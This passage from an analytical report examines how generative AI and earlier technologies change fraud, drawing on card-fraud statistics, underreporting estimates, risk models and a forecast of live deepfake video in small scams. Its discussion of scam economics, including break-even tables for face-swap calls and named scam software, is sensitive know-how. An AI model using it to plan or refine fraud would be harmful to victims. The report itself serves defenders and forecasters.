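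| Chatbots that hold the conversation | Labour per conversation | Lone offenders more than compounds | Platform and payment accounts | Account closures; baiting | No field count |

The last column is the weakest because banknotes are the only case where official counts cover the old method, the new method and the offenders over a decade.

### Starting a fraud and making it pay

A capability gain might matter only when it removes the limiting step. Email and internet calls fit this rule. Before email, postage and the sorting office had held back fraud letters. Counterfeit banknotes don't fit, because thousands of newcomers started printing notes even though spending them was still the limiting step.

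The rule fails because it treats the number of offenders and the amount stolen as one thing. The number of offenders depends on how hard it is to start. Anyone who shopped with cash already had everything else that counterfeiting required, so many people took it up. The amount each person could steal depended on the limiting step, and it stayed small. Chatbots made one part of getting started easier for would-be hackers but left the others, such as finding victims, as hard as before, so neither the number of offenders nor their takings seems to have changed much.

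Removing one limiting step in a fraud always leaves another. In advance-fee fraud the limit moved from postage to answering replies, and in the marketplace example it moved from labour to replacing closed accounts. How far a fraud grows therefore depends on how soon the next step limits it.

### Access to a target and proof of a claim

Offenders need access to a target, but they can either have it already or get it from the new tool. Employees with expense accounts, customers with a recent purchase, policyholders and cash shoppers already had access. Senders of advance-fee emails and robocalls had no earlier connection with their victims, and the new tool supplied one. A gain can therefore be dangerous even when few people already have the opportunity to use it. Widespread access does not guarantee many offenders either, as the 745 employees at 174 companies in AppZen's data suggest.

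A forged object should also matter most where the verifier accepts it as sufficient proof, as with receipts, refund photographs and the more lenient identity checks. Victims of advance-fee letters and phone scams instead have to judge a story for themselves, with no payment record to compare it with.

Banknotes are a different kind of exception because the offender has to get past a cashier for every $20 note. In 1993 the average cheque fraud cost a bank $640, the face value of 32 such notes. If each note had a hypothetical 95 per cent chance of being accepted, the chance of passing all 32 would be about 19 per cent, whereas a cheque forger needed to succeed only once. The number of checks an offender must pass for each dollar stolen may therefore matter as much as how strict each check is.

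### Small sums and defenders who do not bear the loss

We might expect the number of offenders to grow when the payoff from each attempt falls below the level that triggers scrutiny. The $32 receipts and the $7 refund fit this well, and British card fraud fits too. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that the average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while the number of cases roughly doubled between 2016 and 2025.

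Large frauds are an exception. Arup lost $25.6 million, and losses in the investment complaints that mentioned AI in the FBI's 2025 figures averaged about $145,000. Victims of these frauds authorise the payments themselves and believe they are legitimate, so a warning from the bank may not stop them. Small payoffs help to explain a rise in the number of frauds, but they explain little of the money lost.

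Finally, fraud should grow where the people able to stop it are slow or lose nothing by letting it through. Chinese shopping platforms passed the cost of false refunds to merchants. In 2023 the three largest banks that own Zelle, an American payment service, reimbursed only 12 per cent of scams in which customers had authorised the payment, according to a US Senate investigation cited by Satyam and colleagues. Banknotes are again an exception. The American government was slow to redesign them, but shopkeepers bore the loss on each false note and could check the notes themselves.

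Defenders do pay in Britain. Since October 2024, banks there have had to reimburse most victims of authorised payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money. UK Finance says victims got back 88 per cent of the losses covered by the rules in the first year. Losses still rose by 19 per cent in 2025, to £576.4 million.

The total combines two kinds of fraud that moved in opposite directions. Losses fell by roughly 13 per cent, to about £139 million, where the victim meant to pay a genuine person or firm and the offender diverted the money. Losses rose by 35 per cent, to £437 million, where the victim paid the intended person, but that person was a fraudster offering a false investment, romance or product. Banks can check whether the name on an account matches the name the customer typed, which helps against diverted payments but does nothing against a fraudster who gives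 a real name. Making defenders bear the loss seems to help when they also have a check that works.

The comparison is imperfect because victims of investment and romance fraud may take years to notice it, so some of the 2025 losses come from frauds that began before the rules. The prospect of a refund may also have encouraged more people to report. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, is campaigning for technology and telecoms companies to share the cost, and stresses that 66 per cent of authorised fraud cases begin online and 17 per cent through phone networks.

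### Whether total fraud rose

The cases give little evidence about fraud as a whole, because a new method can spread while an older one shrinks. Only a total would show the net effect. The main American and British fraud totals all rose in 2025.

| Source | Reports or cases, 2024 | Reports or cases, 2025 | Losses, 2024 | Losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | 2.64 million | 3.03 million (+15%) | $12.8 billion | $15.9 billion (+24%) |
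| FBI | 0.86 million | 1.01 million (+17%) | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion (+26%) |
| UK Finance | 3.68 million | 4.06 million (+11%) | £1.23 billion | £1.28 billion (+4%) |

The FTC and FBI figures overlap because the FBI passes complaints to the FTC's database. The FBI total covers all internet crime, of which fraud makes up 45 per cent of complaints and 85 per cent of losses. UK Finance counts each card or account as a case and leaves out failed attempts, whereas the American agencies also count people who spotted a scam and lost nothing.

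Fraud losses grew faster than the number of reports in the United States, while the reverse happened in Britain. A small number of very large losses largely explains the American pattern. FTC (2025) breaks down reports from people aged 60 and over.

| Reported loss | Reports, 2020 | Reports, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 60,930 | 84,776 | +39% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 6,965 | 19,679 | +183% |
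| Over $100,000 | 1,136 | 5,125 | +351% |

The 5,125 people in the last row made up 5 per cent of the older victims and lost 68 per cent of the money, an average of about $318,000 each. AppZen's 745 employees together claimed less than half that average with generated receipts. A boom in small frauds could therefore go unnoticed in the totals. Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025* reports that the median loss in the FTC's data fell from $498 to $414 while the total rose, which suggests that small and very large losses both became more common.

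Frauds also rank differently by number of reports than by money lost. The FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), says that among people who named a contact method, text messages were the most common, but frauds that began on social media caused the largest losses. According to FTC (2026), reports of government impostors rose by 40 per cent, partly because of messages about unpaid road tolls.

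More than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, $11.4 billion, involved cryptocurrency, and these losses accounted for about half of the year's increase. Cryptocurrency makes cash-out easier because an offender can receive money from abroad without a bank that might stop the transfer. That fits the cases, in which the difficulty of moving money repeatedly limited the fraud. But the FBI applies the label to any complaint that mentions virtual currency, so some of these victims would probably have paid another way.

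AI accounts for much less of the recorded increase. Complaints that mentioned it involved $893 million, or 4.3 per cent of all losses. Even if AI had caused all of those losses, and none of them had replaced losses from older frauds, it would explain about a fifth of the $4.3 billion rise since 2024. The true share could be larger, since many victims never learn that AI was involved.

### People who never report

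Most fraud victims don't report it to any official body. The FTC cites a study in which 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service. *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony from Congress's auditors, cites a 2015 Justice Department estimate that 15 per cent of fraud victims go to the police.

With rates this low, a slight change in willingness to report can look like a large rise in fraud. If the share of victims who complain rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent, reports would rise by nearly 15 per cent with no change in fraud, enough to match the entire increase in FTC reports in 2025. More people may be reporting because of publicity, easier forms or the hope of a refund.

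Attempts to correct for underreporting produce very wide ranges. The FTC estimates that older Americans lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024, compared with $2.4 billion reported. The estimate depends mainly on how often people with large losses report them, which nobody knows well. For Americans of all ages, the agency's highest estimate for that year is $195.9 billion.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) instead scales up the FBI's figures. Its totals for all crimes, for cryptocurrency and for AI are each about 7.1 times the reported amount. The fixed multiplier gives a sense of scale but no new information about the trend, so the federation's 25.8 per cent increase is the same as the FBI's.

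Changes in definitions and data collection add to the uncertainty. Bagdoyan says the US government has no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of how many there are. When the auditors asked the FBI for a 2023 scam total, staff had to compile one, which came to about 589,000 complaints and $10.55 billion.

The FTC's database takes reports from nearly 180 sources, and the list changes. *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025) announced five new contributors in 2025 that mostly supply reports of business and government impostors, and reports of that kind of fraud jumped the same year. For 2024, the FTC reported that the number of fraud reports was stable but the share of people who said they lost money rose from 27 to 38 per cent. Fraudsters may have become that much more successful in a year, but a change in who reports could produce the same jump.

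The FBI's categories have shifted too. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. The toll messages explain some of that 17-fold rise, but part of it probably reflects a change in how staff sorted complaints, since each complaint gets only one crime type.

Banks supply the British totals, so these depend less than the American ones on victims' willingness to complain to an official body. They show a record number of cases, but losses are below the £1.31 billion of 2021 and 6 per cent above 2020, much less than the rise in prices. It is therefore hard to explain both the British and American figures by technology alone, since offenders in both countries could use the same tools.

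### Costs that grew with the payments

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2012) and its 2019 follow-up, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, separated three kinds of crime that headline estimates tended to add together. Traditional offences that had moved online, such as tax and welfare fraud, cost a typical citizen a few hundred pounds, euros or dollars a year. Payment fraud, whose methods computers had transformed, cost far less. New crimes that exist only because of computers cost less than a pound a head.

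Between the two studies, phones replaced computers as most people's main device, social networks spread and many services moved to the cloud. The researchers still found the overall picture much the same, though this stability was relative. Payment fraud more than doubled in value but fell slightly as a share of payments, because payments grew even faster.

British card fraud has followed a similar course since. Losses were £618.1 million in 2016 and £594.9 million in 2025, and fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent. Forecasters who expect a new tool to raise fraud as a share of spending are therefore predicting a break from the pattern in payments. Not every fraud follows that pattern. Reported American losses to internet crime rose fivefold between 2020 and 2025, from $4.2 billion to $20.9 billion, far faster than the economy, though the reporting problems apply to these figures too.

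### Chip cards and the move online

Payment cards offer the best evidence on displacement, because the industry changed one step on a known date. A magnetic stripe holds fixed data that a thief can copy onto a blank card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so copied data is of little use in a shop with a chip reader. The chip does not protect online purchases, as Morris pointed out in 2004.

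In October 2015, the American card networks began charging counterfeit losses to the bank or the shop, whichever had not adopted chips. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, a 2018 Federal Reserve report, gives the totals before and after the change.

| | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with the card present | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | −$0.77 billion |
| Remote card fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | +$1.17 billion |
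| All card fraud | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion | +$0.40 billion |

Displacement cannot explain all of the $1.17 billion rise, because online shopping was growing too. American online retail sales rose by about 15 per cent in 2016, according to the Census Bureau. If remote fraud had grown at the same rate, it would have risen by about $0.51 billion. The remaining $0.66 billion, or 56 per cent of the rise, is the most likely size of the displacement. The displacement is unlikely to have exceeded $0.77 billion, the fall in card-present fraud, unless thieves earned more online than they had in shops. Growth in online shopping therefore accounts for between a third and a half of the increase, assuming remote fraud was not already outpacing online sales.

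The British figures cover a longer period and suggest that displacement played a smaller role. Shops there began to require PINs in the mid-2000s, but counterfeit losses peaked only in 2008, at about £170 million, because thieves took copied cards to countries without chip readers. UK Finance attributes the decline since then to the use of chips in Britain and their spread abroad. By 2016 counterfeit losses had fallen to £36.9 million, while remote purchase fraud had risen from about £328 million to £432.3 million. Over the same years the internet's share of British retail sales roughly tripled, from about 5 to about 15 per cent. If remote fraud had grown as fast as that share, it would have passed £900 million, so growth in online shopping was more than enough to explain the rise.

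After 2016 there was little counterfeiting left to displace. Between 2016 and 2025, counterfeit cases fell by about 90,000 while remote cases rose by 1.76 million. Even if every one of those counterfeit cases had become a remote one, displacement would explain only 5 per cent of the rise. Losses did not rise in line with cases, because the average remote fraud fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance credits one-time passcodes for that fall, although thieves now trick customers into revealing them.

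Closing one route in the United States reduced the rise in total card fraud but did not reverse it. Thieves with stolen card numbers could move online with little extra skill. A home counterfeiter who faces a better banknote has no equally convenient alternative. The amount of fraud displaced therefore depends on what else criminals can do with the same resources.

### Seven cases that became known

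These comparisons rest on only seven cases. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the cases cover at most seven of them, so counting cases cannot separate the effects of the conditions. The cases also overlap. Five depend wholly or partly on AI tools that spread within about three years, and several involve the same banks and payment systems.

All seven cases are known because journalists, police or companies noticed them. Like lists of crime harvests, they therefore leave out the improvements that criminals ignored. If most of those improvements also reached people who had an opportunity to commit fraud, for instance, then reaching such people would be useless as a warning sign.

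The older cases rest on more independent evidence than the newer ones. The Secret Service and the Federal Reserve counted false banknotes, and neither sold printers or detectors. Much of the evidence on generated receipts, refund pictures and scam payments comes from AppZen, Emburse, Forter and Chainalysis, whose products become more attractive when such frauds spread. A difference between the old cases and the new ones could therefore be due to who did the counting.

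BioCatch, a security company that contributed a foreword to the British report, found 62 per cent more scam attempts in 2025 at nine financial institutions, while UK Finance counted 7 per cent more authorised frauds. Both figures can be right, since the first covers attempts and the second covers losses. But a reader who saw only the first would expect far more harm than customers suffered.

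## A procedure for forecasting the next case

Every pattern in the seven cases has exceptions, so a forecaster cannot predict a new fraud by matching it to the most similar old one. The cases are more useful for deciding what to ask, and in what order. The procedure below combines lessons from the cases and from the record of earlier forecasts. No published source sets it out as a whole, and nobody has tested it by forecasting a fraud before it happened.

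### From a list of proofs to four forecasts

1. List frauds by what the verifier accepts as proof. A shop may accept a photo of damaged goods, a bank a picture of a document, and a grandparent a familiar voice. Ekblom's questions about new products are easier to answer once such a list exists.
2. Split each fraud into steps and put a rough cost on each, including the offender's time. Separate the costs that an offender pays once from those that recur with every attempt.
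3. Mark the limiting step. If it is not obvious, suppose that each step in turn became free, and see which change would add the most fraud.
4. Write down what a general tool would have to do to make that step cheap, in a form that someone can measure. "Better pictures" is too vague. The share of words that an image generator spells correctly is measurable.
5. Count the people who already have the opportunity, such as employees who file expense claims.
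6. Assume the limiting step has gone, and find the next one. It determines how far the fraud can grow.
7. Estimate how long the verifier needs to notice the fraud, choose a new check and introduce it. A shop can start asking for video calls the same week, but the American government took eleven years to follow the advice to redesign its banknotes.

The forecaster then makes separate forecasts of the share of the fraud that uses the new method, the number of offenders, the number of attempts and the money lost. One figure is not enough because these can change by very different amounts. Home printers, for example, changed the method of counterfeiting and brought in thousands of offenders, but the total value of false notes rose much less. Each forecast needs a date, a probability and a named data source that will settle it.

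Whether a forecast comes true can depend on which source measures the outcome. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) cites a projection that generative AI will contribute to $40 billion a year in American fraud losses by 2027. The FBI counted $893 million in AI-related losses in 2025, the first year it published such a count, according to PPC Land. The FBI's figure would have to grow 45-fold in two years to match the projection. It could easily fall far short even if a broader estimate that allowed for unreported fraud came close.

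### Indicators that may move first

Official totals appear months after the offences, so forecasters also need earlier signs.

| Indicator | What an early change would look like | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of forgery services | A step becomes cheap while the next one becomes dearer | Prices also fall when quality drops or customers leave |
| Platform detections | More fakes per million items checked | A better detector finds more even if nothing has changed |
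| Insurers' claims data | More altered photos in small claims | Slow to appear; mergers and new checks change the count |
| Forum talk | A topic reaches a stage of fraud where nobody discussed it before | Gangs and ordinary customers rarely post |
| Developers' misuse reports | New kinds of request from banned accounts | Each developer sees only its own service and chooses what to publish |

Prices are most useful when compared with one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that the price of a forged document falls from $15 to $5 while the price of a usable bank account rises from $100 to $300. Forgery has become easier, but getting an account is now the limiting step, so total fraud may barely change.

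Forum talk is most informative about the later stages of a fraud. In Sundriyal and colleagues' data, the hacking and techniques communities already used AI vocabulary before ChatGPT, so an increase there was a weak guide to what would follow. The banking and laundering communities had not mentioned AI once in the 58 months before it. A steady stream of AI posts in those communities would be a real change, though the eight in the data are too few to show a trend. Replies may also help. Posts about AI drew unusual attention in the stolen-data communities, where they were rare, but among hackers they drew no more than other posts did.

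Developers' reports could reveal a new method before any victim complains. But Mai and colleagues observe that incident reports rarely name the model involved or explain how existing defences performed. Without those details, a forecaster can't tell whether the offender needed a new capability. Downloadable models leave a larger gap, because developers can't see what people do with them on their own computers.

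### Published estimates of AI's added risk

Several research groups have tried to put numbers on AI's contribution to cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, described nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. For each, they estimated

expected yearly loss = offenders × attempts per offender × chance of success × loss per success

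An attack succeeds only if the offender completes every step, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given success at the one before. The team estimated these chances for a world without useful AI, then asked how they would change if offenders had an AI that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. The problems came from two benchmarks of hacking skill, one made of competition exercises and the other of real software flaws.

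Because the four factors multiply, a forecaster can use logarithms to divide an increase in losses among them. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the chance of success by 50 per cent, losses would triple. Attempts would account for 63 per cent of the rise (ln 2 / ln 3) and success for the other 37 per cent. Across the nine models, no single factor consistently accounted for most of the increase.

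The estimates come from expert elicitation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the links between a model's abilities and real harm are too complex to derive directly. Experts therefore use a version of the Delphi method, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence.

The human experts covered only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small companies. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. For the other eight attacks, including phishing, a language model simulated five experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible ones. On the ransomware attack, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of offenders, were up to 70 per cent lower than the humans', and its estimates of the total increase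 in risk sometimes differed from theirs more than tenfold.

Amateur phishing showed the largest increase from the AI of late 2025. That result depends on the simulated experts, and neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people. The model also assumes that every offender makes full use of AI, although the forum studies found slow and patchy adoption. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their checks compare experts with one another, and nobody has compared the estimates with later crime.

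The general approach is still sound. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that dividing an attack into steps can reveal a bottleneck where people rarely succeed without AI. It predicts that controlled studies of how much AI helps people will replace some of the expert opinion. Mai and colleagues' fraud test is a step in that direction, although it measures how much AI could help rather than how much fraud it adds.

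*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) instead works back from reported incidents to estimate that deepfake-enabled "pig butchering" (romance-baiting) had about 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. The FBI received 4,356 complaints of AI-related investment fraud in 2025. If 4.8 per cent of victims complain, that implies about 91,000 victims, so the 1.24 million estimate must include many scams whose victims never mentioned AI. According to the paper, nobody can tell how many of the known complaints really involved deepfakes. The paper is more useful for distinguishing the number of victims from the number of people scammers approached, since a rise in victims could come from more attempts or from more effective ones.

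### Live video fakes in scams worth under $1,000

Criminals have used video impersonation to steal large sums. In 2023, police in Baotou, in northern China, said a fraudster used face-swapping software on a video call to pose as a man's friend and obtain 4.3 million yuan ($622,000) (Reuters, *‘Deepfake’ scam in China fans worries over AI-driven fraud*). *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister’s Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026), from the Singapore university SUTD, summarises a case in which fake video meetings with political leaders helped fraudsters take more than S$4.9 million from a businessman. The question here is whether software that replaces a caller's face and voice live will become common in scams that take less than $1,000.

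The proof in these scams is the face of someone the victim knows or has come to trust. The offender must find the victim, learn whom to imitate, obtain pictures and an account to call from, hold the conversation and collect the money. Software can already change a face convincingly during a call on ordinary equipment, which is what the scam requires. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes Haotian AI, a program marketed to scammers that works on WhatsApp, Zoom and Teams. During a Teams call, a journalist watched a colleague use a gaming laptop to take on the journalist's face, and the illusion held when the colleague touched his nose and chin. Like OnlyFake, Haotian AI is a purpose-built service rather than a general tool.

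Small cases may have existed for years. Deccan Herald reported that a retired official in Kerala, India, sent 40,000 rupees (about $490) in July 2023 after a video call from an apparent former colleague. Two weeks later, the police were still asking WhatsApp whether the caller had used a deepfake, according to The South First's *AI-based deepfake fraud case*.

Software has made it cheap to fake a face, but a person still has to make the call. Compound workers bring in up to about $400 for their employers in a 12-hour day, or $33 an hour, so an hour on a small scam has to earn at least that. A 20-minute call to a target who is already talking to the scammer costs $11 in lost earnings. If the scammer also has to find and research a new target, the work takes perhaps 90 minutes and costs $50. The table shows how often the call must produce a payment that the scammer would not otherwise have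 received to cover these costs, assuming the scammer keeps 80 per cent of each payment after paying someone to move the money. It leaves out the price of the software, which adds less to the cost of each call as the number of calls grows.

| Payment requested | Offender keeps | Target already talking | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $160 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 3 |
| $500 | $400 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 8 |
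| $1,000 | $800 | 1 in 72 | 1 in 16 |

Live fakes can therefore be worthwhile in small scams, mainly to persuade people who are already interested but want to see a face. 404 Media's *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here* shows that individual fraudsters were already using them in romance scams by 2025. An offender starting from scratch would usually do better to look for richer victims.

The next limit is the number of small scams that reach a video call. Quartz (2026) reports that about 1 million Americans complained of impostor scams in 2025, that four in five lost nothing, and that the median loss among the rest was $700. At least 100,000 people therefore lost less than $1,000. The percentages in this table are guesses about such losses in 2028 and assume that the number of reports stays the same.

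| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offender posed as a friend, relative or partner | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Of those, included a live video call | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Of those, used live replacement | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of all losses under $1,000 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 3.75% |
| Reports in the year | 50 | 300 | 3,750 |

If 4.8 per cent of victims report, 300 reports would represent about 6,000 victims.

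The first row is low because most bank and government impostors don't need a familiar face. The second row is low because phone calls and messages are cheaper, and because a scammer can avoid a real conversation. VietNamNet reported that a Hanoi woman video-called an account she thought was her daughter's and briefly saw her daughter's image before the call dropped. A message blamed the poor signal and asked for money, and the woman sent about $52,000. A brief clip and an excuse will often be enough to steal $500 as well.

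Potential victims can respond immediately by ringing the real person on a known number. The man in Kerala did so, but only after a second request for money. Banks will respond more slowly because, as Satyam and colleagues explain, a payment the customer authorised shows few of the usual signs of theft. Automatic detection is at an early stage. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025), for example, describes a proof of concept that tracks the caller's gaze to look for fakes.

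On these assumptions, live replacement will probably occur in small scams but remain uncommon. The probabilities below are judgements informed by the two tables.

| | Forecast for 2028 | Probability | What will settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method share | Live replacement appears in more than 1% of impostor reports with losses under $1,000 | 15% | A random sample of 2,000 such reports in the FTC's Consumer Sentinel database |
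| Offenders | Authorities have charged at least 50 people over live-replacement scams with a typical loss under $1,000 | 10% | Announcements by the Hong Kong police and the US Justice Department up to the end of 2028 |
| Attempts | The FBI receives more than 2,000 AI-related romance and family-emergency complaints, up from 626 in 2025 | 55% | The FBI's annual report for 2028 |
| Losses | The average loss in those complaints falls below $10,000, from about $30,000 in 2025 | 15% | The same report |

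Someone with access to the database, such as a police force, would have to check the first forecast, because the published figures are not detailed enough. The FTC's list of top contact methods for frauds with a loss includes websites and apps, social media, phone calls, email and texts, but not video calls. In a sample of 2,000, a 1 per cent share would produce about 20 cases and a 0.3 per cent share about six. Anyone reading the sample would miss victims who never realised that the face was false.

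The FBI figures are only indirect evidence, since they also cover chatbots and still pictures, but they would still show a large change. If about 1,340 complaints with an average loss of $500 were added to the 626 complaints of 2025, the average loss for the whole group would fall to $10,000. A rise in complaints without such a fall would suggest that criminals were still using AI mainly for larger thefts.

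Even a boom in small video scams would hardly affect total losses. At $700 each, 100,000 losses come to $70 million, or 2 per cent of the $3.5 billion that the FTC recorded for impostor scams in 2025.

Software that could hold the conversation as well as change the face would raise the forecast most. If a fully automated call cost $1, a $200 request to someone already talking would need to succeed only once in 160 calls to break even. More people may also start to insist on a video call before sending money, perhaps on someone's advice, which would give scammers more reason to fake one. Cheap access to stolen messaging accounts would raise the forecast too, because it would supply both the victim and the identity to imitate. Payment apps could lower the forecast by delaying first payments to new recipients.

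### Whether anyone can foresee the use that matters

A sceptic could object that the procedure starts from knowledge nobody has in advance. A general tool has thousands of uses, and when image generators became able to spell, most people were thinking of posters. The experts who ranked AI crimes in 2019 did not mention false receipts. Explaining why receipts were an obvious target is easy in hindsight, but that doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it.

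Frauds change more slowly than tools, so a forecaster can list the frauds first and check each new capability against them, instead of trying to list the uses of each tool. In 2020, an accountant could have written down that employers reimburse expenses based on a picture of a receipt. The accountant could then have asked whether each new tool could produce that picture cheaply, without having to predict image generators.

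McQuade, in *Technology-enabled Crime, Policing and Security*, supports the premise. He divides crimes into ordinary ones, adaptive ones that are new technological variations on ordinary crimes, and new ones that use technology in a radically different way. He argues that truly new crimes are rare. But he gives no count, and he says new crimes may go unrecognised at first, which would make them look rarer than they are.

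*Predicting Crime*, a Department of Justice Canada review of forecasts for the first two decades of this century, correctly predicted that fraud and counterfeiting would continue with more advanced tools and that offenders would reach more victims in other countries. It also reported a consensus that crime in Britain and the United States would rise slowly until 2010, but crime fell. The kind of crime was easier to predict than the amount, which is a reason to trust the first four steps of the procedure more than the probabilities at the end.

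A list of the proofs that firms accept is less useful when a kind of proof is new. Nobody could have listed pictures of passports as a target before banks began accepting them from strangers online. A forecaster has to update the list whenever a firm changes what it accepts, and the firm's own staff will usually know about the change first. The list will also miss frauds that involve a new kind of victim or payment.

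### False alarms and fast reactions

A firm that doubts a warning can instead wait for the fraud to appear and then react quickly. Preparation is worth its cost, a, when

a < q × (M − m) × ℓ

where q is the chance that the warning is right, M the months a response would take without preparation, m the months it would take with it, and ℓ the loss per month in the meantime.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraud would cost a firm $5,000 a month and take a year to stop. In the earlier example of scouts, about 6 per cent of warnings were correct. Spending $2,000 to keep sample documents and draft a new rule might cut the response to three months. At that rate of correct warnings, this would save about $2,600 per warning on average, so it is worthwhile. A complete defence that prevented the fraud would save only about $3,500 per warning on average, so the firm should not pay $50,000 for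 it before the fraud appears.

Waiting was probably reasonable for most employers facing false receipts. The large American company in AppZen's data had about $35,000 in detected AI-generated claims in a year, so a six-month delay would have cost it about $17,500, plus whatever the software missed. Waiting suits verifiers that can check a claim before paying, change their rules quickly and recover money from a known person. It suits central banks and telephone networks much less, because new notes and new ways of signing calls take years to introduce.

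The sum also changes if monthly losses grow. A fraud that costs $1,000 in its first month and doubles every month costs $7,000 over three months but about $4.1 million over a year. Few frauds could double for that long before running out of victims or bank accounts, but a scalable fraud could double for the first few months, while a slow verifier is still deciding what to do.
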